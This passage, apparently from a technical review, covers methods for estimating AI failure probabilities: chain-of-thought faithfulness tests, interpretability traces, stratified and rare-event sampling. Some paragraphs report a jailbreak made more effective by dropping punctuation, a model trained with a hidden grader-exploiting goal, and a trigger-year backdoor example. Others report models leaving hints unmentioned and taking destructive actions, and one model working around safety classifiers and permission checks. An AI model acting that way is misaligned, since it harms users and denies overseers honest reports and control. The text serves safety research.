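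Tracing every answer this way would take too long, so most tests of written reasoning use hints. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the model mentions the hint. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to mention such hints, gives a number-sequence example. Seven versions of a model all switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0, and only two mentioned the hint.

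*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed an answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A 2025 study had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Part of such differences comes from how acknowledgement is measured. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

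Models that acknowledge a hint in their reasoning tend to leave it out of the final answer, which is often all that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of them, in both its reasoning and its answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young identified these mentions by keyword search, so a passage that brings up the hint only to dismiss it may count as an acknowledgement.

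Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested final answers from newer models and also counted false confessions. They asked each question once with a user's suggestion and four times without it, and required every answer to end with a line naming the information it relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer in the run with the suggestion and at most once in the four runs without it.

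Nine of the eleven leading models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited suggestions that had made no difference in 65% of cases, so its statements were also of little use. Averaging the accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions gives scores from 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to 0.66.

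Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues took a small model's own answers, corrected the last line of each to match the repeated runs, and trained the model on the result. Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50. The first method is still limited for safety work, because training on user suggestions alone made the model's statements about other kinds of information worse.

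A different test checks whether the written steps are enough to reach the answer. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) gives the steps, without the question, to a second system that carries them out. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the second system reproduced 98.1% of a model's correct answers to school mathematics problems, but only 38.5% of its correct answers to questions that combine facts from several documents. Yang treats the shortfall as a measure of unfaithful reasoning. This seems too strong, because steps can be complete even if the model never used them, and they can fail because they leave out a fact the model did use.

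The most useful numbers in these studies for estimating a failure probability don't require explaining the model's output. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong suggestions changed leading models' answers to 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. They measured these failure rates, which apply when the prompt contains a wrong suggestion, by removing the suggestion and asking again.

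### Uses on safety-relevant behaviour

A trace can help identify a condition that triggers a failure, as Lindsey and colleagues showed with a failed safeguard in Haiku. They hid a dangerous word in the first letters of several harmless words and asked the model for instructions. The model spelled out the word, began to answer and refused only after the first sentence. The graph suggested that starting a new sentence helps set off the refusal, so the researchers asked the model to leave out punctuation, and the attack became somewhat more effective. The graph was still incomplete because the decisive step ran through attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

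The researchers also examined a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training by exploiting their known biases. For example, the graders supposedly gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. When they inhibited this feature and related ones, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. In a recipe example, the model's habit of adding chocolate depended mostly on other pathways. This was a test of the method on a planted goal, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for.

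Anthropic has since applied such methods to models it was about to release. In February 2026, it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse features and "activation oracles" (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it monitored internal activations on a large scale in training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that work, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

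Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Its activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while it carried them out. This is evidence against the explanation that the model failed to recognise the problem, and it matters because a developer would fix such a failure differently. Anthropic still rated the overall alignment risk as low.

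The same assessment looked for signs that the model was treating a task as graded, which it often did without saying so in writing. Such signs appeared in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, according to a summary of the card by the firm Digital Applied (2026). When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from the representation of being graded, the model communicated differently about its code, but the code itself was not affected, according to the summary. Anthropic found the signs to be less common in deployment settings, so the 24% figure does not apply to ordinary use.

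Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives a rate closer to a failure probability. In internal use, monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper programs with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This rate excludes any cases the monitoring missed. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

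### From a mechanism to a probability

A trace explains one output. To get from there to a failure probability, someone has to measure how often the same mechanism is active in use and how often the model then fails. Writing M for "the mechanism is active",

P(failure) = P(M) × P(failure | M) + P(not M) × P(failure | not M)

Lindsey and colleagues traced why Haiku credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he did not write. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in chats, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly inhibited the familiar-name features, the model eventually declined to answer.

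Suppose these features are active in 4% of the tool's conversations and the answer is false in 20% of those, while 0.5% of all other conversations contain a false answer. The failure probability is 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.005, or 1.28%. The trace supplies none of these numbers. The two failure rates come from checking answers, which is ordinary testing. What the trace provides is a way to find the relevant conversations cheaply, among millions that nobody could check by hand. (Engineers can also use activations to decide which inputs to test.)

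A feature or probe used to count these conversations will miss some and wrongly flag others. If a probe detects 90% of the real cases, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and flags 1.5% of all conversations, the true share is (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.56%. When a mechanism is rare, most of the conversations that a fairly good probe flags can be false alarms. Even when the probe is right that a mechanism is active, that activity may predict failure poorly. In the hidden-goal model, for example, the bias feature was active in every chat.

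*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) tries to estimate a probability directly from the trace, for systems that look up documents before answering. Correct answers tended to have deep, well-connected attribution graphs, while unfaithful ones had fragmented graphs. A classifier therefore uses the shape of the graph to estimate the probability that an answer is faithful. Averaging these estimates over many real questions would give a failure rate, provided the estimates are accurate for those questions. Here too, checking their accuracy requires answers that someone has marked as right or wrong.

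Failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a model is weak evidence that the model has none. Lindsey and colleagues write that, in a safety case, an unsuccessful search with their methods would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and their search has a 25% chance of finding it if it exists. If they find nothing, the probability that the model contains one falls to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.9), or about 7.7%.

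Other researchers start from many errors instead of one trace. Yang groups similar problems and has a language model compare wrong solutions with correct ones to identify recurring failure modes, such as overlooking a constraint. To measure the effect of each failure mode, he adds it to problems the model had solved and removes it from problems it had failed, in different combinations. He then uses Shapley values to divide the effect on accuracy among the failure modes. The largest value was 0.37, for area calculations in one group of mathematics problems.

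This number is a change in accuracy, unlike a SHAP score for a pixel, so it has the right form for a failure estimate. But it averages over combinations of failure modes that Yang constructed, which may range in actual use from common to nonexistent. The method also has to try every combination, which limited him to five modes per group. When he repeated the analysis on different samples of 40 problems, it found mostly the same modes but ranked them rather differently (rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.44).

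Yang also tested how far results from one problem apply to similar problems. He altered a problem slightly, recorded how often the model solved the variants, and compared this with its success on other problems in the same group. The two rates differ by 23 percentage points on average across the ten groups, although Yang describes them as close. For economics and finance, the model solved all the variants but only 40% of the other problems. The rates for the variants are all multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on as few as six variants. A failure rate measured around one explained example can be badly wrong for the whole class of inputs that the explanation seems to cover.

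## Combining explained conditions into a failure probability

Suppose engineers have found two triggering conditions for the driver camera. Condition A is a head turned past 60 degrees under high light, and condition B is a driver in mirrored sunglasses. They have measured how often each condition occurs and how often the network fails under that condition. A failure probability for the whole camera must also account for inputs that meet neither condition, which make up nearly all of the operational profile.

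### The exposure-weighted sum

The failure probability is an integral over all inputs, so engineers can cut the inputs into regions and add up the results. Let C₁, …, Cₖ be triggering conditions that do not overlap, and let R be the unexplained remainder. The part of the integral that falls in Cᵢ is the probability that the next input meets the condition and the network fails on it. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals the condition's exposure times the failure rate inside it. The total is

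P(failure) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) × P(failure | Cᵢ) + P(R) × P(failure | R)

This holds for any way of dividing up the inputs, even if the conditions do not cause the failures, as long as the engineers measure exposures and failure rates on inputs with the same distribution as in use.

With invented numbers for the driver camera, the sum looks like this:

| Region | Exposure | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
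| Condition A | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Condition B | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Remainder | 0.989 | at most 0.0003 | at most 0.0003 |

The last row comes from 10,000 tests on inputs that met neither condition. The network failed none of them, so by the rule of three, its failure rate on such inputs is at most about 0.0003 at 95% confidence. Conditions A and B together contribute 0.0025 to the failure probability, which brings the total to at most about 0.0028. Although the network fails more often under B, A is the better target for a repair because it accounts for 80% of the 0.0025.

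If the engineers repair both conditions completely, the known part of the failure probability falls to zero. The bound on the remainder stays at 0.0003, because fixing A and B provides no evidence about other inputs. Only more tests of the remainder can lower that bound.

Real repairs are more complicated because retraining changes weights that the network uses for every input. The engineers therefore have to repeat the 10,000 tests on the new network and check that the repairs worked. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) extends the rule of three to k events that nobody has observed in n tests. For all k bounds to hold together with confidence 1 − α, each is set to −ln(α/k)/n. The same correction works for separate sets of tests. With three regions and 95% confidence, the bound on each failure rate is about 4.1/n. If 1,000 tests in A, 1,000 in B and 10,000 in the remainder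 all pass, the failure probability is at most about 0.00045, and 90% of that bound comes from the remainder.

Before the repair, the known part is uncertain too. If the 20% failure rate for A came from 100 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%, and A contributes between 0.0013 and 0.0029. This range is five times as wide as the allowance for the remainder. Adding 0.0025 and 0.0003 therefore mixes an estimate with a bound, so 0.0028 is not a 95% bound on the total.

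### Overlapping conditions

Some drivers turn their heads while wearing mirrored sunglasses, so A and B can overlap. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) address such overlaps in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, where they critique ISO 21448. An example in the standard calculates the rate of a harm by multiplying the rate of one hazardous behaviour by three conditional probabilities. The researchers object that a harm can usually happen in several ways. For example, a sheet of ice falling from a truck can injure the people in an automated car because the car followed too closely or because it performed an evasive manoeuvre badly.

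They therefore add up the products for every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. If combinations overlap, the sum is an upper bound because it counts the overlap more than once.

Suppose half of the inputs in B also belong to A, and the network fails on 80% of those. The overlap then contributes 0.0005 × 0.8 = 0.0004, which the sum counts twice, so the correct known part is 0.0021. Engineers can subtract the overlaps, but they first have to measure the failure rate in each one, and the 26 rules that SEDE produced form 325 pairs. An easier method is to put the conditions in a fixed order and assign every input to the first one it meets. The regions then can't overlap, but engineers have to measure the exposure and failure rate of each redrawn region.

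Putze and colleagues assume that the harm arises only from identified combinations. Their sum has no term for unidentified ones, so it is an upper bound only on the probability of harm from the combinations it includes. They also warn that exposure depends on the system under test. An automated car that works only in traffic jams will have a truck in front of it more often than an ordinary car, so exposures measured with human drivers may not apply to it.

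### Dependence and misfiled inputs

Counting overlapping conditions separately overestimates the failure probability, but wrongly assuming that conditions are independent can make a system look far too safe. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists dependencies among triggering conditions, and between these conditions and driving scenarios, as an open challenge.

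*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In its simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, the researchers estimated the three failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 0.000011. Testing the complete car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so knowing the design reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100.

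The whole saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis because the sensors are of different types (a camera, a lidar and a radar). If heavy spray made the third sensor miss the pedestrian in one of every ten cases where the second did, the probability of both missing would be about 0.0002, 18 times the estimate. Such a link would be undetectable in data with only one miss by one sensor and two by another.

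Engineers can also assign inputs to the wrong condition. Fahmy and colleagues measured failure rates under SEDE's rules in a simulator, which records every angle exactly, but on the road other software has to estimate the angles. Suppose this software, like the probe in the earlier example, correctly flags 90% of the inputs in A and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It then flags 1.89% of all inputs.

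Multiplying this 1.89% by the simulator's failure rate of 20% gives 0.0038 for A, almost double the correct 0.002. The engineers can avoid the error by using the same software for both measurements. If the network never fails outside A and B, and the wrongly flagged inputs include none from B, the network fails on about 9.5% of the flagged inputs, which gives 0.0018 for A. The other 0.0002 is now counted in the remainder, where tests can find those failures, so the total is correct again. At that failure rate, 10,000 tests of the remainder would still have a 13% chance of finding no failures.

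### Dividing the whole input space into cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the entire input space into tiny cells and applies the weighted sum to all of them, leaving no remainder. The model builds on an idea in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. Because the model needs no explanation of any failure, it is a useful comparison for methods that start from triggering conditions.

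The model needs a correct label for each cell. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that images of different classes lie at least a distance 2r apart, so a cell with a radius below r contains only one class. They estimate r from the data. They give each cell the label of the data in it, but if those labels conflict, they set the cell's error rate to 1 to be safe. If a cell has no data, they use the network's most common prediction for random points in the cell as the correct label.

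To estimate a cell's weight wᵢ, which is its share of the operational profile, the researchers use kernel density estimation. This method puts a small, smooth bump of probability on every recorded input and adds up the bumps. To estimate the cell's error rate λᵢ, they feed random points from the cell to the network and count the wrong answers. Both estimates are uncertain, so each has a mean E and a variance V. If all the estimates are independent, the overall failure probability λ has

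E[λ] = Σᵢ E[λᵢ] × E[wᵢ]

V[λ] = Σᵢ ( E[λᵢ]² V[wᵢ] + E[wᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[wᵢ] )

The variance formula shows where more work would help. Uncertainty about a cell's error rate matters most when the cell has a high weight, and uncertainty about its weight matters most when the network often fails in that cell.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the model on a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a network assigns points in a square to two classes that can be thought of as red and green traffic lights. The estimated r is 0.004013, so they use cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They repeat this on two other artificial datasets.

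| Dataset | Error on test points | Plain average over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens problem, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the network makes most of its errors near the border between the classes, where points are also most common.

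The published 97.5% upper bound for the Siemens problem, 0.004899, is too low. It equals the mean plus 1.96 times the variance, but the study's own formula uses the square root of the variance, which gives about 0.0088, nearly twice the estimate. Even this may be too low, because the cells' errors are not independent. Each bump in the density estimate is 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so if one cell's weight is too low, its neighbours' weights probably are too.

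The difference between the estimates and the test errors is more worrying. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that the networks are robust, meaning that small input changes rarely change the output. But if the test points follow the operational profile, as the model assumes of its data, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. The two should then roughly agree, yet they differ by a factor of almost ten for the sparse dataset. The rule for empty cells is a likely cause. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote treats its wrong answer as the correct label, so the cell's calculated error rate is zero. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is largest for that dataset.

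### What happened on images

Images have too many pixels to be divided into a grid of cells directly. Splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells for a 28 × 28 image, a 237-digit number. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers (8 for handwritten digits, 16 for small colour photographs) and divide the compressed space into cells. They test only the cells with the greatest weight.

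For the digits, they tested 170,000 cells and estimated a failure probability of 3.7%, compared with an error rate of 2.35% on the test images. For the photographs, they tested 23,000 cells and estimated 23.4%, compared with 8.5%. At the reported speeds, this would take about 20 hours for the digits and 43 for the photographs on one machine.

The estimates are now higher than the test errors because the researchers also test versions of each image with small random changes to the pixels, and the networks fail on many of these. The model gives every such change the same probability. Real cameras produce changes in light and blur instead, so the 23.4% estimate is not a good forecast for photographs in use. The researchers also left out the variances, so these estimates have no upper bound.

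The untested cells form a new remainder. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the weight and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. This is safe but adds 0.01 to the estimate, four times the whole known part in the driver-camera example. They also suggest giving the untested cells the average error rate of the tested ones, which adds less but assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

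In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend this method by drawing a random sample of regions and taking a weighted average of their error rates. They applied it to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and tanks, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. The estimates stabilised as they sampled more regions. However, every region surrounds a recorded image, so the average doesn't measure the error rate on inputs unlike any in the recordings.

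The wheeled robot example also supports weighing accuracy and robustness together. Dong and colleagues retrained the robot's network on inputs altered to cause errors, which usually makes a network more robust. The network's average precision on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can make it less reliable overall. They also list learning the operational profile of high-dimensional inputs from sparse data as an unsolved problem.

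### What an explanation adds to the estimate

Engineers who can describe where a network fails don't need thousands of cells. They can use a few regions, or strata, and choose how many tests to run in each. The benefit follows from the law of total variance. If I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the stratum,

Var(I) = E[Var(I | Z)] + Var(E[I | Z])

The left side is the variance of one random test. The right side is the sum of the average variance within strata and the variance between the strata's failure rates. If engineers fix the number of tests in each stratum in proportion to its exposure, the differences between strata no longer make the estimate vary.

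For the driver camera, assuming the remainder has no failures, the total variance is 0.00249 and the part between strata is 0.00064, so proportional testing reduces the variance by about 26%. Running more tests where failures are common helps much more. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimate of 0.0025 has a standard error of 0.0005. With 1,000 tests in A and 1,000 in B, the standard error of the known part is 0.00013, which random testing would need about 150,000 inputs to match.

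This comparison makes the explanation look better than it is, because it treats the exposures as known exactly. A 10% error in the exposure of A shifts the result by 0.0002, which is more than the standard error.

Measured gains are smaller. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) considers cases where labels are expensive, such as medical scans that may need a biopsy to confirm. Li, Cao and colleagues first sorted inputs by the network's confidence. This worked very well when the network suited the new data but badly when it didn't, which is when testing matters most. They then chose test inputs whose activations in the last hidden layer were representative of those for all the inputs collected in use. This method needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

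Neither approach needs an explanation that a person can read. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares eight sampling techniques, most of them guided by numbers such as confidence or how unusual an input's activations are. The precision of the estimate depends on how closely the chosen number tracks failure. A rule about head angle and light must also track failure closely, and it may do so no better than a number already available from the network. Unlike such a number, the rule gives engineers a condition that they can look up in other driving data and repair the network to handle.

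If the rule is mistaken and the network fails no more often under A than elsewhere, the engineers waste the tests they ran in A, but the weighted sum is still correct. A mistaken rule does much more harm if they trust the explanation enough to skip testing the remainder.

### Conditions that nobody has seen yet

Engineers can get some idea of what their list of conditions lacks from how often they come across something new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing faced a similar problem when they worked on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Their estimate is

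P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ s / n

where n is the number of observations and s is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, set aside one observation. It is new compared with all the others only if its kind appears once, and this is true of s of the n observations. Strictly, this estimates the chance of something new after n − 1 observations, which is slightly higher than the chance after n.

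Suppose engineers test the camera on 10,000 inputs from the full operational profile and find 29 failures. Of these, 20 belong to A and 5 to B, and the other four don't resemble A, B or one another. The probability that the next input leads to a failure of a new kind is then about 4/10,000, or 0.0004. This estimate is based on the lone failures, so engineers should not let a clustering algorithm such as DBSCAN discard them as noise. The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort failures. If they decide that all four lone failures involve beards, the estimate drops to zero.

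In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using s/n to decide when software is ready for release. They stress that the observations must come from real users, because a tool that generates test inputs finds defects at rates unrelated to how often users would encounter them. Failures produced by SEDE's search or a language model have the same limitation.

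They call s/n a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the average estimate was 0.293 and the average true value was 0.277. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, while a 95% bound would need to be that high in 95% of them.

The meaning of s/n also depends on what n counts. In the simulation, every observation is an encounter with a defect, so s/n is the chance that the next failure is of a new kind. For the camera, this would be 4/29, or about 14%. Multiplying by the overall failure rate of 0.0029 gives 0.0004 again, so reporting 14% as the risk per input would overstate it by a factor of 345.

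When no kind of failure appears exactly once, s/n is zero. That estimate is clearly too optimistic, so the rule of three is the better guide. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes another solution, counting all kinds of program behaviour, including harmless ones. The first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of an error.

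The estimate can be far off for small probabilities. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n observations. With 10,000 observations, the typical error in that case is 0.008, twenty times the estimate of 0.0004. The error is smaller for most distributions, but engineers can't tell from the data alone whether theirs is one of them. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can reliably estimate the unseen probability for every distribution without further assumptions.

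In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) count situations instead of failures. They define blind-spot mass as the share of the operational profile made up of states with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. For 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, with a minimum of five examples, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95%.

This figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the states. For wearable sensors that recognise a person's activity, Pal and colleagues first used 14 activities as states, then added the sensor's tilt to get 44 states and the intensity of movement to get 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, even though the 1,533 recordings were the same. The published shares also use observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate, so a state that never appeared in the data contributes zero.

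A network doesn't necessarily fail in a state for which there are few examples. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as a weighted average of the accuracy in well-covered and blind states, which is the exposure-weighted sum with two regions. If a network is 99% accurate in the 5% of the profile that is well covered, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to almost 100%. Only tests in the blind states can narrow this range.

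## Estimating rare failures with targeted sampling

Stratified testing helps when engineers know which conditions make a network fail and can collect inputs that meet them. It is much less useful for a one-in-a-million failure that nobody has seen. Engineers would need about 100 million random inputs to see 100 such failures, roughly the number needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the estimate.

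Rare failures still matter if enough people use a system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Targeted sampling reduces the number of tests needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. It looks for inputs or outputs close to failure, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces.

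### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the operational profile p. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P(failure) = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx

The estimate from N inputs drawn from q is therefore

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If the sampling distribution q makes an input 50 times as likely as it is when the network is deployed, a failure on that input counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the network fails.

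In the driver-camera example, condition A (a turned head under high light) contributes 0.002 to the failure probability and condition B (mirrored sunglasses) contributes 0.0005. Suppose the network never fails elsewhere, and the engineers know about A but not B. They choose a q in which half of all inputs meet A, so inputs in A have a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 tests, about 500 inputs meet A and about 100 of these cause a failure, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.002. With 1,000 random inputs, they would have seen about two failures in A.

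If q leaves out B entirely, the estimate stays at 0.002 however many tests the engineers run. Including B once in 100,000 inputs is more misleading, because the estimate is then correct on average but wrong in almost every run. Each input in B has a weight of 0.001 / 0.00001 = 100. About 199 out of 200 runs contain no failure in B and give roughly 0.002. The remaining run contains one, which adds 100 / 1,000 = 0.1 and makes the estimate about 40 times too high. Engineers who do a single run will most likely get an estimate that is too low, with a standard error of only 0.0002.

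The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, doesn't reveal the problem. It equals (Σw)² / Σw² and drops when a few samples carry most of the weight, but here all the observed failures have the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that this diagnostic can stay high even when unsampled failures make the true error arbitrarily large. They conclude that it is safer to target a region that is too wide than one that is too narrow. The extra width wastes samples on harmless cases, but it avoids leaving failures out of the estimate. If engineers choose q using an explanation that covers only some of the causes of failure, the estimate will probably be too low for the same reason.

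### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires a good guess about where the failures are. Multilevel splitting approaches them in stages, using a score s(x) that measures how close an input is to causing a failure. For the driver camera, the score could be the highest value the network gives to any wrong pose minus the value it gives to the correct one, so the network fails when the score reaches zero.

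The method sets a series of rising levels L₁ to L₆, with the last at the point of failure, and writes the failure probability as a product:

P(s ≥ L₆) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L₆ | s ≥ L₅)

If each factor is one in ten, the product is one in a million. Each factor is easy to estimate:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the operational profile and set L₁ so that the 100 highest scores are above it.
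2. Discard the other 900 inputs and copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy in small random steps. Reject any step that takes the score below L₁, and accept or reject the others by a rule that keeps the copies distributed like real inputs with scores above L₁.
4. Set L₂ so that 100 of the new inputs are above it, and continue in the same way.

In the sixth set of 1,000 inputs, about 100 cause a failure. If the copies became fully independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23% after 6,000 inputs. Random testing would need about 18.5 million inputs for the same precision. In practice, splitting requires running the network on more than 6,000 inputs, because every copy goes through many small steps and the network has to process the result of each one.

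Splitting can also miss failures. Suppose mirrored sunglasses make the camera's network fail abruptly, while similar faces without them get very safe scores. The first round will probably discard those faces, and later rounds can find the failures only if the random steps happen to add sunglasses.

### What the internals could add

Neither method requires knowing how the system works. Engineers can test an automated vehicle in a simulator as a black box, for instance by varying sensor noise and other drivers' behaviour and scoring each run by how close the vehicle came to a collision. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to pairs of prompts and responses. Splitting repeatedly keeps the pairs with the most severe responses, so it produces examples of failures as well as an estimate of their probability.

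In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising. He gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its earlier outputs might include no near misses, so severity scores would give a search no useful guidance. An estimate based on the model's computation might account for the trigger even if no test has activated it. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, presents such estimates in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* as a possible way to reduce the worst behaviour of AI systems, including models that only appear to share their developers' goals.

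So far, researchers have used internals in more modest ways. They use gradients to guide the search for failing inputs, and activations to choose which partly written outputs to continue. They also extrapolate from observed activations to more extreme ones. Most experiments that test these methods against known probabilities use language models. A language model's failure rate can mean either how often a random input causes a failure or how often a single fixed input does, since the model picks its words partly at random.

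### How often random inputs cause a failure

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simplified version of the first question. The model reads a random input and outputs the token with the highest score, or logit. One chosen token stands for the failure, and the task is to estimate how often the model outputs it.

The researchers tested small transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution and counted how often each output occurred. An estimation method has to get close to these probabilities with far fewer runs.

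Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and samples tokens that would raise it more often. It chooses the token at each position independently, so it can miss combinations that only work together. The second takes a random walk through the inputs, changing tokens and favouring inputs that give the target a high logit. It can find such combinations but may take a long time to move from one to another.

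The other two methods don't search for failing inputs at all. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and calculates how often the gap would close. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the final step that produces the logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
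3. Split each activation vector u into a + b, where a lies along a direction that favours the target token and b is the rest.
4. Combine every a with every b and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations, so the method can estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000 even if the model never output the target token. The calculation assumes that a and b are independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If extreme values of a occur only with values of b that favour other tokens, the method will count combinations that no input produces.

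Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling worked best and that both kinds of method beat random sampling. They propose such estimates as an alternative to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Developers could instead estimate the total probability of such inputs and try to reduce it through training.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a splitting method on the same models and distributions, using 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. Activations can be changed in arbitrarily small steps, which is difficult with text because replacing a word is rarely a small change.

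The method first fits a distribution to the activations that random inputs produce. It scores each activation by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once the score passes zero. At each level, the method copies the highest-scoring activations and moves the copies in small steps. The gradient of the fitted distribution guides these steps, which keeps the activations close to typical ones. The method works on activations near the model's output, so it doesn't have to rerun the whole model for each step.

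The weak point is the fitted distribution, because the estimate depends on its extreme tails, where there are few data or none. Parulekar and Liu chose one with heavier tails than a normal distribution. In tuning runs, the normal distribution had a median error about five times as high. Their choice still treats the coordinates as independent, and they trace some severe underestimates to tails that did not match the real activations. The method may also count extreme activations that no text can produce. (Cumulant propagation, which derives activation distributions from the weights, avoids sampling altogether.)

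### How the penalty changes the ranking

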